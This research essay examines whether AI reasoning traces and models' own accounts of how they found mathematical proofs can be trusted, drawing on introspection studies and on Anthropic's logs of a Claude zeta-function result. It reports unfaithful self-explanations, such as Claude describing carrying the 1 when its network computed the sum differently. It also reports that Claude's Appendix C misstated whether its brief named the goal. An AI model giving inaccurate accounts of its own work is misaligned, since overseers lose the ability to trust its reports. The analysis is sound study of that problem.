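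The trace shows fairly precisely where the turning point is, but doesn't explain it. One paragraph dismisses a different construction, and the next, which makes the observation about CM fields, begins, "A cleaner CM S-unit source is available." If this were the raw text, the jump would suggest that the network had made the connection within a few tokens. In a rewritten text, someone may have cut the pages that led up to it.

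Some of the wording also suggests hindsight. Page 41 introduces "a tempting first count", and page 46 describes a calculation as the naive count "rather than the final argument", several pages before that argument is complete. A model could write this way during a search, especially once it suspected a better method, but a rewriter who knew the ending would also write this way.

The text repeats itself. On page 53 it returns to first principles, and on page 56 it works out, as if for the first time, that the field should come before the primes, which it had already worked out on page 51. The model may have been rechecking its work or have lost track of it, or the document may combine several lines of work. The companion paper's phrase "in one shot" fits a single continuous attempt better, but only the original, with its timestamps and any breaks between lines of work, could settle this.

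One change between the trace and the answer shows how editing can remove the stated reason for a choice. As late as page 71 of the trace, the argument starts from a quadratic field and builds larger fields whose degrees over it are powers of 2. The final response uses a cubic field and powers of 3. Alon and colleagues say the reason for this choice is unclear and point to one line in the chain of thought that mentions "nuisances" with powers of 2. But the verbatim response includes a bracketed remark that using 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues", which are complications specific to powers of 2. The refined file that the mathematicians had may have omitted this remark.

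### What the mathematicians inferred

Arul Shankar noticed that a large majority of the model's thoughts were about constructing a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He took this as a sign of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, a predisposition towards constructions, or some combination of these. The prompt asked for a proof or a disproof in similar terms, so it doesn't explain the preference. But an edited trace is poor evidence of how much of the model's reasoning went to each approach. If the original had 100 pages on upper bounds and 60 on constructions, and the rewriter cut 90 pages on upper bounds and 10 on constructions, readers would see 10 pages on upper bounds and 50 on constructions.

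Shankar also thought that the model worked towards the proof quite methodically once it had the crucial idea. The order of the repairs partly supports this, but the restart on page 53 and the remark on page 58 that the plan "still feels precarious" count against it. Rewriting tends to make a search look more methodical, so the untidy passages that remain are probably better evidence.

Thomas Bloom attributed the result to patience and wide technical knowledge, and wrote that AI often succeeds by persevering with approaches that people would dismiss. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic". He suggested that AI systems can explore such ideas for longer without being overwhelmed. The trace supports both explanations well, because the same idea comes up on pages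 8, 28 and 39 after two apparent refutations. A rewriter could have invented the earlier appearances, but had little reason to. In general, an abridged trace is better evidence that the model considered something than that it didn't.

Gowers asked how few hints an expert would need to find the proof. His list begins with looking for a counterexample and generalising the best known construction. Sawin suggested the next hint, which was to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded. Gowers meant the list as a measure of difficulty, not an account of how the proof was found, but all three ideas occur in the trace. The model had the substance of Sawin's hint by page 8 and still needed thirty pages to make it work. Sawin thought the hint would probably not reduce the rest to an exercise.

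Gowers also considered whether AI explores possible ideas much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the chain of thought, but added that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step. That caution would apply even to a raw trace, which may not reflect all of the computation. The rewritten text may also omit most of the dead ends, so nobody can use it to judge how efficient the search was.

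Victor Wang thought the chain of thought probably indicated that the model had used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers of number fields. The rewritten trace mentions "Hajir–Maire type theorems" several times, and the edited proof paper also credits their method, but the model's verbatim response names neither Hajir nor Maire. Anyone who had only that response would have missed a useful clue about the model's sources. Page 10 of the trace has a vaguer clue, where the model corrects a wrong guess using a "MathOverflow-style" example (MathOverflow is a question-and-answer site for mathematicians).

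### The problems that nobody reads about

The model solved the unit distance problem while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The announcement does not give the size of the collection or the number of failures. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, which helps show whether the success was a fluke, but not how the model does on other problems. In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. His point is about how companies run their models, so it would hold regardless of what the rewriter did to the trace.

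Companies sometimes disclose facts about the search without releasing any reasoning. For First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians posed as a test, OpenAI ran versions of a model that was still in training. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, said the model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested strategies for it to retry. These disclosures matter because a reader who saw only the later proofs might credit the model with choices that a person had prompted.

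OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's published rates. This figure gives a sense of the scale of the search, but it may not include the cost of problems the model failed to solve.

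The October 2026 release was much larger. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, with solutions or partial progress on 372 of the problems (about 9%). Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model got a single prompt for most problems, which limits how much a person can have steered the work. The totals leave about 3,600 problems without a reported advance, but they don't show what the model tried on them, how close it came, or how often it accepted a false proof.

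Testing explanations of the successes, including Bloom's about perseverance, requires the failures too. Suppose the model returned to an abandoned idea in 80% of its successful searches. If it did so in only 20% of the unsuccessful ones, perseverance might well have helped, but if the rate was 80% there too, returning to old ideas wouldn't distinguish success from failure. The 722 manuscripts don't show which is true, because a finished manuscript doesn't normally record how often its author gave up on an idea and came back to it. A random sample of a few dozen raw traces from each group would be enough to reveal a difference as large as 80% versus 20%.

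## What a model can know when asked how it found a proof

Anyone without access to the raw trace can still ask the model how it found the proof, and will nearly always get a fluent answer. How reliable that answer can be depends partly on which parts of the search the model can still access when asked.

### What is left of the search

Suppose a reader asks the model how it thought of proving the theorem about odd numbers by writing the list a second time, backwards.

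If the reader asks the model in the same session and nothing has been dropped from its context, its input still contains the whole trace, including the pairing that failed for three numbers. The model can also use stored activations. As a transformer processes a token, each layer computes numbers called keys and values that later tokens can draw on. The software stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The model can therefore use some results of its earlier computation while it writes its account, perhaps including results that never appeared in the text. If the network had some representation of L-shaped borders when it wrote the list backwards, part of it could still be in the cache.

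Some chat systems delete the reasoning trace once the model has answered, which saves space. When the user asks the next question, the model has the problem and the finished proof, but not the trace or its stored activations. The proof shows that the model reversed the list, but not that it tried another pairing first, so anything it says about that attempt is a guess. The trace of a long search can also be lost in systems that don't delete it, because a model's input has a maximum length, and an agent that works for days usually has to replace its older text with summaries.

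A model given only the logs in a fresh session is in the position of an outside reader. It can search the files, count the attempts and put them in order, perhaps more accurately than a person would, but its activations now come from reading about the search rather than carrying it out. In principle, running exactly the same tokens through the same network would restore the original activations, apart from rounding, because the text and the weights together determine them. But a log pasted into a new prompt is a different input, and a log without the reasoning lacks most of the tokens.

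| | Same session, nothing removed | Same session, reasoning removed | Fresh session with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finished proof** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Failed attempts and written reasons** | yes | no | only if the log includes them |
| **Activations from the search** | yes, in stored form | no | no |

Even in the first situation, the model has no access to the other attempts that ran in parallel, the private work of sub-agents, or any record of the training that made it favour one tactic over another.

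The stored activations are the only thing here that a careful reader of the same text would lack. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use them. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "truth", to the middle-layer activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were the same with and without the injection, so only the stored activations could change the answer. When they asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how stored activations carry information forward, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%.

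So an earlier internal state can affect a later report. But the injected vector was a large disturbance across 22 layers, and whatever made a model think of reversing a list might be much fainter. The result also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The same explanation helped Qwen but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Someone asking about a real discovery can't tell which wording will help.

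### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model that has the activations may still not use them to explain its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal components led Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to answer 95 when they asked for 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked Claude in the same conversation how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

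| | In the network | In Claude's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Last digit** | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5, carry the 1 |
| **Size** | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens |
| **Result** | the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | 95 |

The network adds without carrying. It uses the rough path's estimate instead, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add but not the way the network did it, although it is partly right about the last digit.

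Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain in different ways. Training adjusted the weights to make the correct next token more likely after a sum, so any internal method that produced 95 would work. The model learned to explain sums from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It can predict such text well without comparing the explanation with its own method. A model trained this way will tend to give the textbook explanation whether or not it used that method.

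This evidence comes from one sum in one model, and the tracing method works on an approximate copy of the network. The researchers say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also tested the last-digit path directly. While the model was predicting a journal's year of publication, they replaced the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

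Mathematics has stock explanations. Many books tell how the young Carl Friedrich Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing the first with the last. A model that summed the odd numbers some other way might well describe a similar pairing when asked how it found the answer. A new theorem has no stock explanation yet, but a model can still give a familiar kind of explanation, such as an analogy with a solved case. Claude could explain its chain of length √*X* by the analogy with √*q*, but a number theorist who had never seen the search could give the same explanation.

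### Noticing a planted concept

The researchers had to work out what the network was doing before they could judge Claude's explanation of the sum. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting a known state in the model's activations and asking the model what it noticed. For Lindsey, an introspective report must be accurate, must be one that would have differed if the internal state had differed, and must not be simply inferred from the model's own output. The model must also have registered the state as its own before describing it, so saying "bread" because of an urge to say "bread" is not enough.

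Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, injected a vector like this one, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but mentioned that the ocean remained calm.

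Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can tell which ideas were its own. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. A model might therefore notice if somebody had written a lemma into its transcript, though a sensible lemma would stand out much less than a stray "bread". The experiment also shows that altering the activations can make the model claim a word it never chose.

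In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later studied what models detect by injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. It gave 4,733 wrong names, of which 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

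Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a basis for this split inside Gemma 3 27B. Some components respond to a disturbance by suppressing others that by default make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends largely on different mechanisms in later layers. Removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts at all. If so, a model that says it has no idea how it found a lemma may have information about the process that it doesn't report.

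The models may not even be distinguishing a disturbance inside the network from an odd prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which nobody altered the activations but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had seemed to reproduce Lindsey's result often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also produce correct reports. This criticism doesn't settle the matter for Claude, because people outside Anthropic can't run the same test on the model Lindsey used.

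Finding where a disturbance occurred may also be an easy task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. The fully trained base model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 98.3% of the time early in the model's training, when the model was still guessing. Even on a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A model that can report such an obvious signal may not be able to report anything subtler about its reasoning.

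Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that none of eight open models did better than chance at saying whether somebody had altered its computation, although the necessary information was present inside the models. This is hard to reconcile with the positive results on open models. Ferrara's stricter comparisons, which included random disturbances of matched impact and an observer that saw only the text, may explain some of the difference. The wording of the prompts may also explain some of it, since wording mattered a lot in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment.

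Even if a model could reliably detect disturbances in its activations, that would do little to help it explain a discovery. When a model has a good idea in the middle of a proof, nobody has tampered with its activations, and the idea may be the most natural continuation of what it has written, so there is nothing unusual to detect. To explain the idea, the model would have to report content, such as which earlier lemma or remembered theorem made it likely, and Lederman and Mahowald's models mostly got content wrong.

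### Predicting and describing one's own choices

Other experiments ask models about their ordinary behaviour without altering their activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as what a reply's second character would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. If Llama had no private information about itself, the stronger GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well. Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

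The comparison may be flawed because, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, two models with different training data may differ in ways that give one an advantage without introspection. Binder and colleagues also report that the advantage in self-prediction disappeared on a question close to the hint experiments. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether outside pressure would sway its own answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

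The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write or the length of a reply, any better than by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its reply internally and then checking it for the property in question. That can work for a single word, but not for a derivation too long to fit inside one run of the network. If this is how models know about themselves, they can't use it to reconstruct a long search after losing the trace.

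*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from having the reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had an advantage.

Unlike these studies, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can describe why it chooses as it does, in detail that an experimenter can check. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random preferences, for example a weight of −60 on ceiling height, but the training text showed only the choices. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its reports correlated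 at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Before the model learned these preferences, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports raised the figure to 0.74 for characters whose weights the model had never seen written down.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have separately taught it to describe Macbeth's taste. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examined this possibility in an open model, Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model already chose well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The researchers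 then measured which of the weights added in training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate reports. So accurate reports probably relied on some of the mechanisms behind the choices.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a model's account of its reasons can be based on those reasons. But a preference for high ceilings is a lasting disposition. It is in the weights, influences every choice, and can be reported in a fresh session. A habit of trying induction first is similar, and a model might describe it fairly well. These experiments don't test whether a model can explain a single event, such as why it thought of a particular construction on the sixth day of a search.

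Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, come closer to single events. While a model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", they replaced its activations at one place with activations from the same sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained models to predict such results. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 5.0% for Qwen without it. In a second task, the model had to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen scored 83.4%, Llama 58.1% and untrained Qwen 8.9%. Models that leave hints out of their traces can therefore learn to report the effect of a hint. However, the questions were short, and strictly speaking the trained Qwen was describing the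 original, untrained copy of itself.

Training on correct reports can also produce reports that are right for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report an internal signal accurately in ordinary conditions. When the researchers changed the signal directly, the reports mostly did not change to match, because the models were relying on something else that usually accompanied the signal. Training that also included altered signals fixed most of the problem. A model asked how it found a proof could take a similar shortcut by learning which explanations researchers usually confirm and giving those.

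### What people know about their own ideas

Colleagues usually take a mathematician's word for how a proof came about. Psychologists have been more doubtful of such accounts since "Telling More Than We Can Know" appeared in 1977. In it, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as if by accident, and many then solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third recognised the hint, even when Maier pressed them. One who did not, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, they credited the useless one.

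In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with shared beliefs about what usually causes what, so observers who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fits that description. Nisbett and Wilson did accept that people know private facts, such as what they were paying attention to.

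The replies narrowed the claim. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position appears only when you compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. They thought it more useful to ask when people can report their reasons than whether they can. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have gone from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. In that case they chose by comparing quality, and their denials that position mattered were not exactly wrong. When people report the weights behind their choices, as GPT-4o did, the best correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, only slightly above the trained model's 0.74.

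K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that people's reports of their thinking are most reliable when they say aloud what they are attending to as they work, and least reliable when they have to supply reasons afterwards. A model's reasoning trace resembles the first kind of report, and its later account of how it found a proof resembles the second. This is a reason to prefer the trace when the two disagree. The comparison is imperfect because the model also uses the trace to reach the answer, and training shapes the trace for that purpose.

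The best-known accounts of mathematical discovery were written long after the discoveries. In 1908, Henri Poincaré described his work from about 1880 on what he called Fuchsian functions, which keep the same values when certain transformations act on their inputs. During a break from this work for a geological excursion, he was stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances when it occurred to him that these transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the result later.

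Papers that Poincaré submitted to the Paris Academy in 1880 mention the connection with non-Euclidean geometry, which supports his account of the idea and its rough date. We have only his word that it came to him as he boarded an omnibus. He knew what he had been working on and when the answer came to him, but not what produced it. He thought he had unconsciously tried many combinations and that only the most elegant had reached his attention. That is a theory about his mind, and he could observe such unconscious work no better than his readers could.

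Jacques Hadamard collected reports of this kind in a 1945 book on the psychology of mathematical invention. He recalled that a noise once woke him abruptly and he found he had the solution to a problem, using an approach he had never tried. He also described what he pictured while going through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof takes the primes up to 11, for example, multiplies them to get 2,310 and adds 1. Any prime factor of 2,311 must be a prime larger than 11. Hadamard pictured a confused mass for the first primes, a point far away for the product and another point a little beyond it. His report may be faithful, but nobody could learn the proof from it. A faithful description of a network's activations could be just as unhelpful for understanding where an idea came from.

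### What standard is fair

It would be unfair to dismiss a model's account because the model can't say why an idea occurred to it, since Poincaré couldn't say why his ideas occurred to him. "The length √*X* came up and it worked" might be the most honest account Claude could give of its suggestion, and people who reward fuller answers will get more made-up explanations.

A model's story of sudden insight still deserves less trust than Poincaré's. Many books retell his story of the omnibus, so a model can produce a similar scene by imitation, as it did when it described carrying the 1. Poincaré also remembered his work, however imperfectly, while a model may no longer have its reasoning trace when it answers. A model's account should therefore come with a note of what the model had access to when it gave the account, and the best time to ask for one is before anyone deletes the trace.

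Binder and colleagues' comparison suggests a test in which researchers give the same log to a second model that took no part in the search and ask it for an account too. If the second model's account fits the evidence equally well, the first model's account may still be true, but it deserves no extra trust just because that model found the proof.

A model's stated reasons can be put to a harder test than Poincaré's could. Suppose the model says that the failed pairing led it to reverse the list. Rerunning the trace with and without the passage about the pairing would show whether it mattered, but the researcher can first ask the model to predict the result. If it predicts that removing the passage will cut its successes from 40 in 100 runs to 10, and the actual counts are 38 and 12, its explanation has passed the test. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models could learn to make such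 predictions, at least for short problems. For a search that lasted days, each test would take hundreds of partial reruns, so researchers could check only a few turning points.

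## A model's account of a discovery checked against its logs

Comparing a model's account of its search with a record made at the time takes less work than rerunning the search. Anthropic has released enough material to do this for one result. In August 2026, Claude proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½, as the Riemann hypothesis requires. The best earlier bound was 5/12. Alpöge and Claude's Lean-checked proof of the full hypothesis superseded this result in November, but the August search is much better documented.

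### From half to two thirds

The zeros are symmetric about the line, so those off it come in pairs. For example, a zero with real part 0.7 has a partner at the same height with real part 0.3. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) puts an upper limit on the number of these pairs using a matrix, a square table of numbers. The matrix is symmetric, so it has a list of characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, that are each positive, negative or zero. A formula due to André Weil allows the matrix to be computed from either the zeros or the primes.

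The zeros limit how many eigenvalues can be positive. Each distinct zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Each off-line pair also adds at most one, because its contribution has one positive and one negative part. Suppose a range of heights contains *N* zeros, with *a* distinct zeros on the line and *p* pairs off it. At most *a* + *p* eigenvalues are then positive, while *N* is at least *a* + 2*p*. It follows that

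*a* ≥ 2 × (number of positive eigenvalues) − *N*.

The primes give the sum of the eigenvalues, about *N*, and the sum of their squares, about 4*N*/3. Many eigenvalues must therefore be positive, because if only a few were, they would have to be large to add up to *N*, and their squares would add up to more than 4*N*/3. For *k* positive eigenvalues, the sum of the squares is smallest when each is *N*/*k*. That sum is *N*²/*k*, which stays within 4*N*/3 only if *k* is at least 3*N*/4. At least 2(3*N*/4) − *N* = *N*/2 of the zeros are therefore on the line. For 100 zeros, at least 75 eigenvalues must be positive. Thirty pairs off the line would leave 40 zeros on it and allow at most 70 positive eigenvalues, so there can be no more than 25 pairs.

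Another instance of Claude found an inequality that treats the zeros on the line and the pairs off the line separately. With this inequality, the same two sums gave 4*N* − 2*N* − 4*N*/3 = 2*N*/3, a proportion of two thirds. Fine-tuning the matrix raised the proportion to 67.25%. Lean has checked the result.

### Four accounts, mostly by Claude

Claude described the discovery in Appendix C of the paper, dated 10 August. It drew on the complete transcript of the session and edited the material for length.

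Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is a longer history, also written by Claude. A footnote states that no human wrote or edited any of the text. The opening chapter follows the coordinator, the instance of Claude that talked with the user and launched about sixty sub-agents. Claude compiled this chapter from the coordinator's account and from a provenance study, which used the complete logs to find where each idea came from. The rest of the volume retells two sub-agents' runs. The opening chapter attributes these parts to the sub-agents, and the first part uses "I", but the footnote describes the volume as Claude's rewriting of the logs. The "I" may therefore be an instance that knew about the run only from its log.

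The nearest thing to a log is Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a 68-page transcript of E2, the sub-agent that found the argument for one half. It prints the brief E2 received, its chat messages and the documents it wrote, all with timestamps. Claude added notes afterwards and replaced 47 of the tool calls with summaries. Readers have to trust the summaries, but they can check any fact stated in a note against the message it cites.

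The fourth account is Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and afterwards sent mostly encouragement. It puts the total output at 31 million tokens over two sessions, whereas the paper describes a single session. The difference is an earlier session, recorded in the coordinator's history, which left a list of 106 ideas that had survived review. None of them was a partial proof, and neither of the two successful arguments traces back to the list.

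Agreement between these accounts is weak evidence, since the same model wrote three of them and worked largely from the same logs. What E2 wrote during the run is stronger evidence, because E2 wrote it before anyone knew there would be a discovery to describe. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's edition of it, since the complete session transcript is available only on request.

The current version of Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), dated one day after the first, no longer includes Appendix C. It has a shorter proof and a single appendix, on the Lean formalisation. Its only remaining account of the history is half a sentence about an interactive session. Anthropic's announcement, updated on 13 August to include the revision, refers readers to a separate appendix for Claude's explanation. Claude removed the history from the paper without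 correcting it, although one of its main claims needed correcting.

### What the brief asked for

In a section of Appendix C headed "The accident", Claude writes that the line of work behind the theorem "was not aimed at proportions of zeros at all". According to a later passage, the search turned to proportions only after the one-half claim had survived its first three reviewers. But in the introduction to the E2 transcript, Claude writes that the brief "had named the goal", though it had not suggested the route. The transcript includes the full brief, so readers can check whether it named the goal.

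The coordinator sent the brief at 21:29 on 3 August (all times are UTC). An earlier sub-agent, R4, had used the primes to build a related object with dozens of negative eigenvalues. The coordinator's plan was to use this to count zeros off the line. Each pair of these zeros should produce exactly one negative eigenvalue, so a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues would also limit the number of pairs.

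The brief sets four tasks: prove that the two counts match, compute the negative eigenvalues from primes, find a general limit on them, and look for reasons the approach might fail. Under the third, the coordinator asks, "can the negative-index route REPRODUCE a positive-proportion result?" The negative index is the number of negative eigenvalues, and a positive-proportion result is a proof that at least some fixed share of the zeros lies on the line. The coordinator says reproducing one would be "worth a lot" and points out that having at least 40% of the zeros on the line is the same as having at most 60% off it. It also tells E2 that a ratio of negative eigenvalues to zeros that settles at a constant below 1 would indicate success.

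Appendix C is therefore wrong on this point. The brief included proportions as an explicit goal three and a half hours before E2 reported one half. Nobody had planned the method, however. E2 was directed to bound the negative eigenvalues from above, but it succeeded by showing that there must be many positive ones, an approach that isn't in the brief. The announcement's description of the result as an "unintended byproduct" is more accurate, because Anthropic is comparing it with Sumner's request, which was for the Riemann hypothesis itself.

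There are two possible explanations for the mistake, though both are guesses. The transcript shows that four minutes before the coordinator launched E2, it described the same idea to Sumner. It called the aim a "density theorem", meaning a limit on how many zeros lie off the line, and didn't mention proportions. A writer who relied on that conversation and skipped the briefs could easily have missed the goal. The model may also have fallen back on a familiar kind of story, in which a discovery depends on a lucky accident.

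Appendix C is also imprecise about other outward events. It attributes R4's finding to one of the "barrier investigations", which studied why known methods fail, but R4 had been trying to construct a mathematical object that would imply the Riemann hypothesis. It describes the user as asking whether the proportion could go higher, but according to the coordinator's history, Sumner set a specific target by typing "Push it to ⅔". However, the coordinator had predicted the request three minutes earlier.

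Much of the appendix matches the log. E2 found the intended route empty before it turned to the positive eigenvalues. The coordinator responded to the one-half claim with the words "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three reviewers who could not see one another's work.

### Thirty-seven minutes of near-silence

The transcript gives a detailed chronology of how E2 reached one half.

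| Time | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | The coordinator's brief |
| 22:18 | E2's argument that the planned count will be zero |
| 22:31 | A script with a column that certifies positive eigenvalues |
| 22:48 | The first row of the script's output |
| 23:10 | The start of a test with planted off-line zeros |
| 23:33 | After 22 silent minutes, a look at the output |
| 23:48 | After 15 more, the complete argument for one half |
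| 01:03 | E2's report to the coordinator |

E2 gave up on the planned route early. At 22:18, before running any computation, it argued that the matrix could have no negative eigenvalues wherever mathematicians had already located the zeros, because all of those zeros are on the line. It then wrote a script to confirm this over a wide range of primes. One column of the output shows how many eigenvalues must be positive, calculated from the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. The column seems out of place in a table about negative eigenvalues, but this calculation is the half of the eventual proof that comes from the primes.

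The first row covered 639 zeros and used primes up to 100. The column listed 80.8% of 558 eigenvalues, or about 451, as certified positive. The formula for on-line zeros then gives 2 × 451 − 639 = 263, so at least 41% of the 639 zeros must be on the line. E2 had both numbers at 22:48, but the first sign that it had combined them is in the note it began at 23:48.

In that hour, E2 worked on how soon a hypothetical off-line zero would produce a negative eigenvalue, and lost time to an overloaded computer. Over the next 37 minutes or so, its only visible action was to look at the results. The note that followed, headed "THE DUAL USE OF INERTIA", contains the whole argument: the count of pairs, the estimate from the primes, the limit as the heights grow, and a comparison with earlier records.

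Claude's notes on the transcript give two possible explanations for the column. E2 may have added it for the brief's original purpose, because every eigenvalue known to be positive is one fewer that could be negative. Or E2 may already have thought of using the positive eigenvalues to count on-line zeros. According to the notes, there is not enough evidence in the record to tell which explanation is correct.

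The surrounding work somewhat favours the first explanation. E2's outline for its report, written at 22:12, has no section on positive eigenvalues. After writing the column at 22:31, E2 spent another 40 minutes on its planned work. It tested the idea within minutes of writing the note at 23:48, so it would probably have done so sooner if it had already seen a way to beat a record that had stood since 2020. But the log doesn't rule out that E2 had the idea earlier and finished its assigned tasks first.

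E2 read the finished table 15 minutes before it began the note, so the table may have prompted the idea, but E2 may equally have had the idea in the 22 minutes before it looked. The absence of negative eigenvalues can't have surprised E2, because it had typed that result into a caption in the script before the table had any rows. If anything in the table helped, it was more likely the out-of-place column, where the number of certified positive eigenvalues rises from about 451 to about 615 as the primes go up to a million.

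The model's thinking text might settle the matter, but the exported log doesn't contain it. The log has 35 thinking blocks, each empty except for a coded signature that gets longer the more the model thinks. According to the notes, the software recorded the session this way, and Anthropic did not cut the text for publication. A reader can therefore tell that E2 was thinking, and roughly how much, but not what about. Rerunning the model from 23:33 with and without the column would test whether the column mattered, but the export alone isn't enough to restore E2's full input at that moment.

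The transcript is this readable because the coordinator had instructed E2 to put all substantive reasoning into files. Parts of these files resemble a reasoning trace. In one proof, E2 writes that a term it had treated as negligible is "NOT small" and strengthens an assumption to compensate. In another, it stops, writes "hmm", and switches to a weaker claim that it can justify.

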